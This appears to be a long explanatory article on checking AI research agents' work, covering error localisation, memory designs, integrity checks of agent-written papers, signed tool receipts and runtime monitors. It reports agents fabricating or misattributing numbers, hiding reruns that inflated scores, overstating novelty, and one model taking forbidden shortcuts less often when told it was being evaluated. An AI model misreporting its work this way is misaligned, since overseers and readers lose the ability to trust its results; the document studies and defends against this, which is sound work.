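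One finding doesn't depend on Claude's judgment. The researchers searched the raw logs of 58 runs by Magentic-One, a system in which one agent coordinates several others. In 26 runs, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of those, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The people who labeled the collection blamed an agent other than the coordinator for 21 of these 25 failures. Tracing a wrong result to its origin therefore means considering the harness as well as the agents.

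### Finding the first mistake

Repairing a chain of results requires finding where it went wrong. Rahman and colleagues turned 1,423 of their runs into a benchmark called TRAVERSE and asked six leading models to read each run and name the step with the first mistake. The table lists how often each model named the exact step in failed runs.

| Model | Software repair | Computer use | Biological analysis |
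|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 29.9% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 32.3% | 63.2% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1% | 22.7% | 52.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% | 27.7% | 36.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.1% | 32.2% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 24.6% | 39.5% |

Each model found the first mistake in at most a third of the longer runs. The failed biological analyses averaged 12 steps, compared with 28 for software repair and 35 for computer use, and their shorter length probably explains much of the difference in results. All six models predate GPT-6 and Gemini 4, so current models may do better.

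The models often came close to the right step. GPT-5.5 named a step within three of it in 48.7% of the software runs. That may be accurate enough for a person deciding which part of a log to read. It is less useful for choosing a checkpoint, because a checkpoint saved even one step after the mistake still contains it.

Telling whether a run had failed at all was easier, but the models made opposite errors. In software repair, GPT-5.5 flagged 82% of the failed runs, but 39% of the runs it flagged had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only 32% of the failed runs.

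The researchers then trained a much smaller model, called Scout, to do the job. Scout has 4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. It first learned from analyses of 1,904 runs. Gemini 3 Flash wrote these analyses with access to the correct labels, and the researchers kept only those whose verdicts matched the labels. Scout then practised by writing its own analyses and received a reward for accurate ones.

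The design of the reward mattered, because most steps in a run are correct. Suppose the reward were the average of two shares, the share of correct steps that Scout accepts and the share of wrong steps that it catches. A model that called every step correct would score (100% + 0%) ÷ 2 = 50% without finding a single mistake. For failed runs, the researchers multiplied the two shares instead:

reward = 0.7 × (share of correct steps accepted × share of wrong steps caught) + 0.3 if the verdict on the whole run is right

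Now a model that marks every step as correct scores zero on a failed run. One that accepts 90% of the correct steps and catches half of the wrong ones scores 0.7 × 0.45 + 0.3, or about 0.62.

Scout located the first mistake more accurately than the larger models on runs it had not trained on. It also helped choose between several attempts at the same task. On the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0, the success rate was 90.2% when Scout's ratings determined the choice, 84.3% when Gemini 3.1 Pro chose, and 81.8% for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6. The gains over single attempts were smaller in software repair, from 75.6% to 78.0%, and in biological analysis, from 50.1% to 53.2%, though Scout's training included no biological analyses.

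Choosing between attempts doesn't correct errors, so at least one attempt has to be right. If every attempt reads the same wrong constant from a shared notes file, none will be. This method also requires several complete runs, which uses a lot of compute when each run takes days. The researchers suggest that a model like Scout could monitor a run in progress and stop the agent at its first mistake, but they haven't tested this.

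### Keeping the record and discarding the lesson

An agent could avoid storing conclusions at all, rather than searching its memory for wrong ones. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou tested such a design, which they call Anti-Persistence. It keeps the trajectory and outcome of every past task. When a new task arrives, the agent uses those records to write advice for it, and the harness deletes the advice when the task ends.

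They explain the method with an invented household task, in which the agent has to heat an egg and put it on the dining table:

1. The harness looks up the ten most similar past tasks and how each one turned out.
2. It chooses one of four ways to use past experience: supply old trajectories unchanged, extract patterns worth copying, draw up a plan, or list mistakes to avoid. Here it chooses the list of mistakes.
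3. It retrieves up to five trajectories that suit this choice. In the example it takes three failures and one success for contrast. In one failure, the agent tried to heat a tomato without picking it up. In another, it put a potato on the table before heating it. In the third, it searched the cupboards for a microwave that was in plain view.
4. A model turns these into advice: hold the object before heating it, heat it before putting it down, and go straight to the microwave.
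5. The agent follows the advice and finishes in six steps.
6. The harness saves the new trajectory, the outcome and the choice it made in step 2. It discards the advice.

The choice in step 2 depends on a score for each of the four options:

score = average past reward + 0.5 × √(ln N ÷ n)

N is the number of similar tasks found, and n is how many of them used the option. The reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, minus a small penalty if the option needed an extra call to the model. Recent and closely related tasks count for more in the average. The second term favours options that the agent has rarely tried. In the example, listing mistakes has an average reward of 0.65 and was used in two of the ten tasks, so it scores 0.65 + 0.54 = 1.19. Drawing up a plan comes next with 0.84.

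The researchers tested the design with three open-weight models on text-based versions of household tasks, online shopping and simple science experiments. Each agent learned from 500 attempts at training tasks and was then tested on new ones. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and benchmark, the success rate was 59.9% with Anti-Persistence, 53.5% when memory held only trajectories, 49.0% when it held only conclusions and 49.3% when it held both. Anti-Persistence also used slightly fewer model calls than the alternatives, about 9.3 per task compared with 9.5 for trajectories alone.

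The memory that held only trajectories also contained no conclusions, so the further rise from 53.5% to 59.9% must come from writing new advice for each task and choosing how to write it, rather than from deleting conclusions. A separate comparison isolates the effect of storage more closely. Both versions of the agent used fresh advice for the current task, but one then discarded it and the other saved it for later.

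| Model and task | Advice discarded | Advice saved |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, household tasks | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout, shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household tasks | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Saving the advice lowered Llama 4 Scout's performance on household tasks so much that the model did no better than with no memory (29.3%). The performance of Qwen3-Coder-Next, the stronger model, fell much less. Better models may write fewer bad rules or follow them less blindly. If so, a leading research agent would gain less from this design than the averages suggest.

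In some tests, keeping conclusions worked as well or better. With Gemma 4, the memory that held both trajectories and conclusions scored 56.3% on the science tasks, against 54.1% for Anti-Persistence; Reflexion, an older method that stores an agent's written reflections, scored 98.0% on household tasks, against 97.3% for Anti-Persistence. Both gaps are within the variation between repeated runs, so they are best read as ties.

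A test with 30 tasks involving everyday apps gives a clearer reason to keep good conclusions. GPT-5.5 wrote two sets of instructions, one correct and one in which every item contained a wrong rule. Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded on 23% of the tasks without instructions, 40% with the correct ones and 20% with the wrong ones. Compared with having no instructions, it completed about five more tasks with the correct ones and about one fewer with the wrong ones. An agent that discards all its conclusions loses this benefit and has to work out again what it already knew.

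Filtering conclusions might preserve the benefit while removing the harm, but the one test of this had mixed results. GPT-5.5 reviewed each new conclusion from the shopping tasks before the memory system stored it. This raised the success rate of the conclusions-only memory from 38.7% to 46.0%. But when the researchers added the approved conclusions to Anti-Persistence, its success rate fell from 56.0% to 44.0%.

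Anti-Persistence prevents agents from directly reusing stored advice, but errors can still recur because trajectories shaped by bad advice stay in memory. The researchers acknowledge this, but they measured only success rates, not how often errors recurred.

The design also depends on a success signal that research lacks. In the household and shopping tasks, the benchmark reports whether each attempt succeeded, and the harness uses this result to select trajectories as examples. In research, a script with a silent error can still finish normally. If the harness counted every script that finished normally as a success, it would store the run that printed zero US sales as a good example, and a later agent could copy that run's filter.

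## Reported results that do not match the work

When the agent in the sales task reported no US sales, it accurately described the output of a faulty script. An agent can also run sound code and then describe the work wrongly, as in the note that gave the number of hospitals as 40 when the analysis covered 37. Such mistakes do the most harm in a final report, because many of its readers never open the code or the logs.

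### Four ways to misreport an accuracy of 0.91

Suppose a hospital asks an agent to develop a model that predicts from triage notes which patients will need a bed. The agent reports that its model classified 91% of the test patients correctly.

When an agent reports that a model scored 0.91, the number is a *fabrication* if no executed work produced it, and a *misattribution* if it came from a different experiment, metric or run. *Selective reporting* means leaving out completed results that would change the conclusion, and *overstatement* means claiming more than a real result supports.

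| | Where the 0.91 came from | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Nowhere, since the agent ran no test | Proof from outside the model that the test ran, or a new test |
| Misattribution | An older model, while the new one scored 0.87 | A link from every number to its run, and tables that code fills in from the result files |
| Selective reporting | The best of twenty attempts, with the other nineteen left out | A log of every attempt, a selection rule fixed in advance, and a test of the chosen model on new patients |
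| Overstatement | A valid test at one hospital, reported as proof that the model works everywhere | A narrower claim, or tests at other hospitals |

The best of twenty attempts can look like progress when nothing has improved. Suppose the scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0.89 and a standard deviation of 0.01. The highest of twenty will on average be 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, or about 0.91. If the attempts differ only by luck on these particular patients, the chosen model will score about 0.89 on new ones. Tracing the 0.91 to its run would not reveal the problem, because the new model did get that score.

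### How many papers fail an integrity check

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim et al., 2026) tested nine agents on 15 open research problems in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. Scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, each proposed an unpublished follow-up to their own work. For each problem, the agent received the original paper with its code and data, ran new experiments, and submitted a paper with its own code and logs. Its instructions required every number in its paper to match a log entry. The agent had no time limit, and the harness could restart it up to five times if its work was incomplete.

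GPT-6 Astra then graded all 135 submissions four times against checklists that the scientists had reviewed. Only 21 passed the integrity check: 11 of GPT-6 Astra's own 15, six from GPT-5.6 Sol and four from Claude Opus 5.5. No submission from the other six agents passed. Only one submission included everything the instructions required, and none met the scientists' standard for a successful follow-up.

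The 114 failures fall into overlapping categories:

| Problem | Submissions |
|---|---|
| The paper doesn't match the code | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the recorded evidence | 85 |
| The paper claims work that the agent did not complete | 68 |
| The agent used held-out test data during development | 23 |
| Comparisons or conclusions are misleading | 21 |
| The paper misreports the results of the method used for comparison | 15 |
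| The code contains typed-in results that the paper presents as computed | 2 |

A paper fails the check if it fails a single criterion, so a failed check doesn't mean that most of the paper is false. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same judgments in *Beyond fabrication* and counted 469 failures on 2,376 integrity criteria, or about 3.5 out of 17.6 per submission. But the strict rule explains only some of the failed checks. If passing 90% of the criteria were enough, passes would rise from 21 to 31, and the same six agents would still have none.

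Many of the failures were small discrepancies. One agent claimed 400 rounds of training when its logs showed 320, and another claimed ten repeats when it had run nine. In one of the more serious failures, a paper described a physical model with a term that the final simulation never applied.

Papers from longer runs tended to be less accurate. The median run took 9.2 hours for submissions that failed and 2.3 hours for those that passed. This seems to be because the slower agents were also less accurate, since Alfaqeeh and colleagues found no clear effect of run length after controlling for the agent and the task.

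An earlier estimate comes from MLR-Bench, a 2025 benchmark in which agents chose their own machine-learning projects. According to Lee and colleagues, coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in roughly 80% of its tasks. *Into the Unknown* reports a similar failure rate (84%), but its tasks and criteria were different, so the similarity doesn't show that agents have stopped improving. The MLR-Bench figure also combines invented results with real but invalid ones, so it doesn't show how common fabrication was.

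### Real numbers from the wrong source

Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the submissions by hand to separate fabrication from misattribution. They excluded 45 that were settings or extraction errors, which left 211 claims about results. The agent's files supported 158 of these. Another 47 appeared in the files only as the result of something other than what the submission claimed, and six had no source in the files.

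So 47 of the 53 unsupported numbers, or 89%, came from the wrong source. The sample contained too many of the claims that were easiest to verify, and correcting for this lowers the share to 81%, about four in five. The annotators found mix-ups like these:

| What the paper reported | What the number was in the agent's files |
|---|---|
| The average error of the proposed method | The standard deviation of the error in another run |
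| The fidelity of the proposed method | The fidelity of the method it was supposed to improve on |
| An average over three repeats | The result of a single repeat |
| A factor of 1.57 in the number of quantum operations | The 1.57 seconds that one step took |

Some of the six numbers without a source came from earlier publications, and the agent may have calculated others while writing without saving them, so it did not necessarily invent them.

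### Why finding a number in the files proves little

One automatic check is to search the agent's files for every number in its report. In the two samples that Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled, this check accepted 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers. It accepts misattributed numbers because they are, by definition, somewhere in the files.

An invented number can also match a stored value by coincidence, which weakens the check further. A reported accuracy of 0.91 matches any stored value between 0.905 and 0.915. If the files contain 200 accuracies spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, each has a 2% chance of falling in that range, so an invented 0.91 has about a 98% chance (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰) of matching at least one. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues changed the last digits of reported numbers to make them wrong, they still found about 88% of the altered values somewhere in the files.

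That result also weakens the finding that four in five unsupported numbers were misattributed. An invented number would often match something by chance, and an annotator could then mistake it for a real number from the wrong source. The factor of 1.57 that matched a timing might be such a case. Coincidence is less likely when the paper reports a standard deviation as an average of the same quantity. The researchers say few numbers matched unrelated lines, but they don't count how many of the 47 fit each pattern. Misattribution was clearly common in these papers, though its exact share is uncertain.

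### Checking a number by its context

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that compares the description of a number as well as its value. It uses fixed rules and no language model:

1. It extracts a number from the paper along with the surrounding words. For a number in a table, it uses the row label, column header and caption.
2. It searches the result files and logs for values that round to that number. It skips the agent's prose and code, since a number there is no evidence that an experiment produced it, and it also ignores bulk data.
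3. It scores how well the label of each matching value fits the words around the claim, and keeps the highest score.
4. It repeats the search with ten *decoys*, slightly different numbers placed in the same sentence. For 0.912, the decoys are 0.902, 0.904 and so on up to 0.922, without 0.912 itself.
5. It certifies the number if the score is at least 0.12 and higher than the score of every decoy.

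The score measures the overlap between two sets of words:

score = shared words ÷ √(distinct words in both sets together × words around the claim)

Suppose nine words surround a claim and a label has four. If they share three, they have ten distinct words in total, and the score is 3 ÷ √(10 × 9), or 0.32. If they share only one, the total is twelve and the score is 1 ÷ √(12 × 9), or 0.10, which is too low.

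In one paper, the checker found a reported entropy of 0.8749 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". This match scored 0.38, higher than any decoy, and the checker certified the number. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which occurred 24 times in the agent's files. The best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, so the checker did not certify the result.

The context score is meant to catch misattribution, and the decoys catch coincidences. With the context score alone, the checker certified 18.9% of the numbers that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. Adding the decoys cut this to 1.3%. Neither fully protects against mix-ups between similar results. If the labels for the hospital's old and new models differ by one word, a number reported for the wrong model could still pass.

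On the 211 hand-labelled claims, the checker performed as follows:

| | Supported by the right source | Not supported |
|---|---|---|
| Certified | 78 | 7 |
| Not certified | 80 | 46 |

The numbers the checker certified were right in 78 of 85 cases (92%). But the researchers estimate, from submissions they set aside for testing, that it certifies only about 23% of the claims in a typical paper.

Of the 126 claims marked "not verified", 80 (63%) were supported. A reader who rejected all 126 would discard 80 good numbers to catch 46 bad ones. The checker fails to certify good numbers for several reasons. A sentence that reports many results contains many words that don't belong to any one label, which lowers the score. In a large table of similar results, the decoys may match as well as the correct source. Sometimes a vaguely labelled log line scores higher than the correct source.

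The language model Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the annotators, accepted more of the supported numbers than the checker did (about 95%), but also more of the unsupported ones (19 of 53, compared with seven). In a test on claims that the researchers had not used for tuning, 51 of the 52 numbers that both methods accepted were supported. A person could then concentrate on the numbers that only one method or neither accepted.

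Across 99 submissions, the checker certified an average of 76% of the numbers from GPT-6 Astra and 63% from GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 8% to 17% from each of the other agents. The average for GPT-6 Astra comes from four submissions, because the checker could not process that agent's other submissions.

Claude Opus 5.5 was at 14%, although its integrity scores had been close to those of GPT-5.6 Sol. One possible reason, which Alfaqeeh and colleagues present as a hypothesis, is that the integrity check includes only two or three criteria per paper on the source of numbers. An agent could do well on these by getting its main results right, even if many of its other numbers are hard to trace.

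### A second judge

The figure of 21 passes depends on the model that did the grading. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the submissions with the same instructions and checklists that GPT-6 Astra had used. Claude passed 12 of them, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six. Claude passed seven that GPT-6 Astra had failed, and it failed one that GPT-6 Astra had passed.

Both judges were highly consistent when they regraded a submission, so random variation explains little of the gap. The researchers did not have people settle the disagreements, so it is unclear which judge is closer to what an expert would decide. Scientists did check some of the original grading for Lee and colleagues, but they answered questions about the papers' aims, weaknesses and quality, not about whether the numbers matched the logs.

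The judges did agree that OpenAI's agents failed the fewest criteria, followed by Anthropic's and then the open-weight models. Claude was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, but with only 30 submissions this could be due to chance. Even if a different judge doubled the overall number of passes, most of the 135 submissions would still fail.

### Undisclosed attempts and overstated claims

The clearest example of selective reporting comes from InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test, which gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a better way of training a language model. The researchers compared the results with a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen.

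Both agents reran nearly identical training runs when they struggled to make progress, which gave random variation more chances to produce a high score. Fable 5's report mentioned the reruns only briefly, and only for some of the measures. Sol's report did not mention them. After excluding the gains from reruns and allowing for slower training, the researchers credited Sol with 15% of the published method's improvement. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, although its report claimed one.

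Selective reporting may be more common than integrity checks suggest. The judge in *Into the Unknown* found it on only 5% of the relevant criteria, but a judge that examines the submitted files can easily miss attempts the agent deleted or never saved. Owen and Bye's account also draws on the agents' transcripts.

Both agents also overstated the novelty of their methods. They described the mechanisms in detail but barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had probably seen the published method in training, built part of that method but did not mention it in the report. Owen and Bye point out that such reports need not contain a directly false statement.

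In *RIDAR*, Siow, Xin and colleagues (2026) looked for these problems in 300 complete trajectories. The agents worked on 50 tasks, mostly in machine learning and mathematics, using six combinations of model and harness. Two AI agents searched each trajectory for 14 kinds of violation, including fabricated results, incorrect citations and breaches of resource limits. They found 3,964 violations, with at least one in 299 of the 300 trajectories.

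Misdescribed work and overstatement together made up 58% of the violations. In one run, an agent using Kimi K3 removed a fabricated efficiency figure for a competing method after recognising that it had never measured it. It had no valid figure for that method, but it still concluded that its own was the most efficient of its kind, an overstatement that depended on the figure it had removed.

On 60 trajectories labelled by experts, 87% of the violations the detector reported were real, and it found 83% of those the experts had marked. The 14 categories include errors such as a wrong publication year in a citation, so the share of runs with a violation, 99.7%, is not an estimate of how many runs reached a false conclusion.

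### Correcting a report before the run ends

Someone who finds a misreported result after the run can only warn readers or redo the work. Siow and colleagues therefore tested a version of their system that works during the run. A monitoring agent reads the trajectory as it grows and keeps notes on the task's goals, its limits and the results so far. When there is enough evidence of a violation, the harness describes it to the research agent. If the research agent tries to finish, the harness keeps the session open until the monitor has reviewed the remaining steps and the research agent has had a chance to correct its work.

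The researchers ran 20 tasks with three combinations of model and harness, then compared each of the 60 monitored runs with an earlier unmonitored run. The monitored runs ended with an average of 9.4 violations, 36.8% fewer than the 14.9 in the unmonitored runs. The largest reductions were in fabricated and misrepresented citations and in descriptions that contradicted the records.

This is promising, but the true benefit could be smaller. GLM-5.3 both monitored the runs and proposed the violations for the final count, so mistakes it tends to miss could go undetected at both stages. A second model reduced this risk by checking its proposals and searching for omissions. The agents in the monitored runs also had extra opportunities to revise their work, and the comparison doesn't measure how much they would have improved if the harness had only asked them to check everything again.

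In eight of the 60 pairs, the monitored run ended with more violations than the unmonitored one. The researchers found that the monitor had missed 85% of the 67 violations that remained in those eight monitored runs, often because they became apparent only from the complete trajectory. In another 10%, the time for corrections ran out before the feedback reached the agent. Incomplete repairs explained the rest. Better detection would therefore probably help more than stronger instructions to obey the monitor.

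### Inaccuracy and intent

These studies provide good evidence that agents' reports are often inaccurate, but much less evidence of why. A mismatch between a paper and a log doesn't show whether the agent made a careless mistake or tried to mislead. Siow and colleagues call one of their categories "scientific reporting manipulation", but its definition requires only that a record contradict the description.

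Some false claims are honest mistakes. In one run from *Into the Unknown*, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four mathematical methods at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. It then wrote a program to check that every experiment had finished, using the list of experiments from the launch script instead of the plan. The program therefore reported that all 41 runs were complete, although four planned experiments had never started. Lee and colleagues found similarly lenient checking in 58 of the 64 trajectories they read.

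InnovationEval provides stronger evidence that an agent knew what it was doing. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and the transcripts show that both agents recognised the practice would inflate their scores. Owen and Bye still consider it unclear whether the agents were cheating deliberately, confused or behaving incoherently. A model's written reasoning can be unreliable evidence of its beliefs, as Anthropic concluded when it revised its explanation of Claude's break-ins.

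A newer model may misreport its work in ways that are harder to notice. The forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 reported numbers slightly different from those in its code, which concealed what its solution did. The explanations seemed so honest that peralice at first suspected the grader's flags were false alarms.

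In one test environment, Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt stated that the environment measured agents' behaviour. This difference suggests that the shortcuts were not purely accidental, though the statement may also have made the model more careful. The results come from a few days' work, and the post describes them as very tentative.

The direction of the errors could provide evidence about intent that doesn't depend on a model's reasoning. Accidental mix-ups should make an agent's method look worse about as often as better. The labels in *Beyond fabrication* record whether a number came from the wrong source, but not whether the mistake favoured the agent's method. Even if most of the errors favoured the method, that would not prove intent, because an agent that rechecks only disappointing results would produce the same pattern.

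Readers need the same correction whether an agent misreports a result by accident or on purpose, but how to prevent the error depends on the cause. Code that copies results directly into a paper's tables would prevent many accidental mix-ups. It would not stop an agent that intended to report a false 0.91, because the agent could write that number into the result file under the right label. The number would then appear in the table and pass the checker.

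## Checking tool outputs and results

An agent can write a false result, such as 0.91, into a result file because the file is inside its own sandbox. If the harness also kept a copy of each command's output outside the sandbox, a reader could discover that no command had produced the number. But the agent could then run a script that only prints 0.91, and the number would appear in the saved output without being a real result.

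Checking a result therefore involves two separate questions. Its *authenticity* is whether a tool call really ran and returned this output. Its *correctness* is whether the output is the right answer. In the sales task, where the true figure was $1.86 million, all four combinations are possible:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| A call returned it | A script with the correct filter prints $1.86 million | A script with a guessed country name prints 0 |
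| No call returned it | The agent guesses $1.86 million and happens to be right | The agent reports $2 million without calculating it |

A reliable record of tool calls shows which row a number belongs in, but not which column.

### How a receipt works

A *receipt* is a record of one tool call, written and signed by the harness and not by the model. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes a system that works as follows:

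1. The model requests a tool call, such as a search for emails from Alice.
2. The harness runs the search and creates a receipt with an ID, the tool's name, the time, the number of results and key facts such as the sender. It adds a *hash* of the input and of the output, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data.
3. The harness computes a signature from the receipt and a secret key. The model has no access to the key, so it can't sign a receipt for a call that never happened.
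4. The harness gives the model the output and the receipt's ID.
5. The model writes its answer and labels each claim as, for example, a tool output or an inference, with the ID of the receipt that supports it.
6. A separate program checks the signatures and compares the claims with the receipts.

If a search returns 3 emails and the agent says there were 5, the program looks up the receipt, finds a count of 3 and flags the claim. The signature is meant to stop anyone from changing that count afterwards, but in the formula Basu prints, it covers the ID, the tool's name, the two hashes and the time, not the count. Someone who could edit the stored receipts could therefore change the 3 to a 5 and leave the signature valid. Adding the count to the signed fields or recounting the emails from the original output would close this gap.

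Basu tested the system on 1,800 constructed scenarios in four languages, 1,200 of which contained a deliberate error. It detected 91% of the errors and wrongly flagged 4% of the error-free responses, with a delay of about 12 milliseconds. Asking the model the same question twice and flagging any differences detected only 45%. Detection varied with the type of error:

| Error in the agent's response | Detected |
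|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool had returned results | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact | 89.1% |
| A wrong count | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as a tool output | 82.3% |
| A source that the agent never opened | 78.4% |

The scenarios contained equal numbers of each type, so these rates average 87%, a little below the overall figure Basu reports. Inferences are harder to catch partly because the system relies on the model to label them honestly.

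A flag's usefulness depends on how often agents make such errors. If 50 of 1,000 responses contained one, the system would flag about 46 of those and 38 of the 950 good responses, so just over half of its flags would be correct.

Responses that the system labelled "fully verified" were correct 98.7% of the time, and most of the exceptions came from mistakes in the tool's own data. That figure probably wouldn't hold for research. An email search is an established tool that usually works, whereas a research agent writes many of its own tools. A script with a silent error still gets a valid receipt, so the system would accept "no US sales".

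### Attaching a receipt to the right claim

A number can be misattributed even when its receipt is genuine, because the receipt may come from the wrong run. In *Actions with Receipts*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by having the harness compute a single hash from four things: the exact words of a claim and their position in the answer, the source passage the agent cites, the sequence of events that led to the answer, and the version of the source the agent saw. If anyone moves the receipt to another claim or run, the hash no longer matches.

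The researchers made 1,280 such substitutions, and their system detected 1,275. They also tested simpler records on cases where a receipt had moved to a different claim. Keeping citations and an execution log separately exposed 18% of these cases, and giving both the same run number raised this to 23%. The combined hash exposed 99%.

A valid receipt doesn't show that the source supports the claim. Hu and colleagues altered receipts in nine ways, for instance by changing a quotation or the order of events, and the system rejected all 144 altered receipts. But it accepted all 16 false claims that shared enough words with their sources. Its basic rule for support requires only that half of a claim's words appear in the cited passage. If a log contains "hot days raise admissions in 37 of 40 hospitals", the claim that "hot days raise admissions in all 40 hospitals" passes because seven of its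 eight words are in the log.

A stricter rule requires every number and name in the claim to appear in the passage, and rejects certain contradictions. On 384 pairs of claims and passages that people labelled, it wrongly accepted 7.3% of the unsupported claims, compared with 32.3% for the basic rule. It might still accept the claim about all 40 hospitals, since the number 40 appears in the log.

Both systems assume that the harness records events truthfully, so the signing key and the stored receipts have to be outside the sandbox, like the key that protects memory entries.

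A receipt for research code also has to record more than one for an email search. If the agent runs the script heat.py, the tool's input is the command that starts the script. A hash of that command stays the same when the agent rewrites the script or replaces the temperature file. The harness would have to hash the code and data as well for a reader to know which version produced the 4.1%. The reader could then rerun the same analysis, but would get the same wrong answer if the script leaves out three hospitals.

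### Checking whether the answer is right

*Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (Padhi, 2026) gives the most detailed account of checking an AI system's results. Padhi, whose training in mathematics was one university course in multivariable calculus, spent about two months working with Claude on problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things. The problems were posed by the mathematician Doron Zeilberger and his collaborators. Padhi and Claude solved five and made progress on two more.

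Claude supplied the ideas and proofs and wrote all the code. Padhi chose the problems, decided when to give up on an approach, and ran every computation on hardware Claude could not access. A person therefore handled every output before the work continued. An agent that runs its own code does not wait for a person unless its harness requires it to.

Padhi adopted each check after an error that it would have prevented. The main rule was to compare every result with something already known to be correct before building on it. In one problem, Claude had derived a chain of five steps and verified each against the one before, which shows only that the steps agree with one another. Padhi then ran a 20-line script that compared the output of the whole chain with seven independently known values, and all seven matched. Two of those values had not been used in the work on the chain.

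Before using a new tool on an open problem, they tried it on a solved one and found that a routine in a published algebra library failed on the examples in its own documentation. Without that test, they would probably have blamed the mathematics for the failure.

They also ran controls that should fail. One formula for counting permutations had a component for certain special positions. Without that component, the formula gave wrong counts exactly when there were such positions. If the reduced formula had also always been right, the full formula's correct counts would have been no evidence that the component worked. The health agency could similarly shuffle the temperatures among the days of each month. If the script still found a 4% effect of hot days, it would be picking up something other than heat.

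The last kind of check was to derive a result by a separate method. One problem involved Chomp, a game in which two players take turns biting a rectangular chocolate bar. Each bite removes a square and everything below it and to its right, and whoever takes the poisoned top-left square loses. Zeilberger and a collaborator had asked for a bar with at least three winning first moves. Padhi and Claude found that a 10 by 42 bar has exactly three, then confirmed it with a calculation on a different set of positions and a separately written program.

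Claude wrote both programs, so they could share the same misunderstanding of the rules. Agreement with other people's earlier results guards against that. For example, the programs found two winning first moves on the 8-by-10 bar, matching a mathematician's earlier discovery.

### Errors that looked like results

Padhi's list of mistakes shows why these checks were necessary. One program limited the degree of some polynomials using an incorrect bound. The sequence it computed was correct up to about the 104th term and wrong after that, so comparing the first few terms with known values could not have revealed the error.

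An attempt to fit one equation to the entire sequence exposed the error. In the Fibonacci sequence, for example, each term after the second is the sum of the two before it. If a program computed the first 104 terms correctly and the rest wrongly, this rule would hold at first and then fail. The test doesn't need published values for the later terms, but the sequence must follow a rule.

Another program had a sign error in an equation describing an exponential factor, which spoiled two days of output. They identified the cause when they noticed that the discrepancy was exactly twice a known term, which is what a wrong sign produces (A + B differs from A − B by 2B). A random-looking discrepancy would have been much harder to diagnose.

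The third case was a search that wrongly found nothing. The program looked for a solution to a system of linear equations, but rounding during division had corrupted the numbers in it. A small example shows how rounding can remove a solution:

x/3 + y = 0 and x + 3y = 0

These two equations are the same apart from a factor of 3, so x = 3, y = −1 solves both. If a program replaces 1/3 with 0.3333, the equations are no longer equivalent, and the only solution is x = 0, y = 0. In Padhi's project, the program reported that no useful solution existed, however far it extended the search.

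The program counted the candidate solutions before comparing them with the data, which made it possible to tell why a result was empty. If there were no candidates, the search had been too narrow. If there were candidates but all of them failed, the problem had been formulated incorrectly. An agent searching a database could similarly report how many rows it had before and after each filter.

Checks can be faulty too. In one case, a program dropped the fractional part of some coefficients, which made a correct equation appear to fail its test. In another, a method that extrapolates from finitely many terms gave estimates of a constant that seemed to have settled at 0.5212860373. The error came to light only when a longer calculation, done from scratch, gave 0.52128605909, which differs from the eighth significant digit. The new value was trusted because three ways of extrapolating agreed.

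According to Padhi, comparison with a known quantity exposed every error on the list, and reading the code or the argument exposed none. This is good evidence that comparison works, but weaker evidence that reading doesn't, because an experienced mathematician might have spotted some of the mistakes by reading. The list also includes only errors that were found, so it can't show how many were missed.

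A comparison tests a result only on the cases compared. For one family of Chomp positions, the formula 2b − 3 is correct for every width b from 2 to 6, but at width 7 it gives 11 and the correct value is 12. Padhi therefore labels each claim as proved, verified by machine over a stated range, or only supported by data. Claude had reported patterns seen in five cases as confidently as identities it had verified exactly.

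Claude was useful for designing checks once Padhi asked for them, but Padhi thinks Claude would have produced "a confident and substantially incorrect document" if it had worked unsupervised. The project had no unsupervised run for comparison, so this is one user's judgement.

### Code that passes its tests and gets the physics wrong

In *LQCDMASTER*, Gao, Miao and colleagues (2026) measured how much comparing results with known answers adds to ordinary software tests. Their agent, LQCDMaster, writes programs for lattice quantum chromodynamics, in which physicists calculate the properties of particles such as protons by simulating quarks on a grid of points in space and time. A single wrong sign or index can make a program calculate the wrong quantity, and the output may still look plausible.

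The agent includes several safeguards. A second model criticises its plans and code, a physicist can review the plan, and a conventional program generates the most error-prone formulas. With GPT-5.4 as the model, all 70 programs in the test ran to completion. The researchers then compared the outputs with those of programs written by experts:

| Result | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the expert's program | 63 | 56 |
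| Differed only by an overall sign or phase convention | 3 | 3 |
| Wrong | 4 | 11 |

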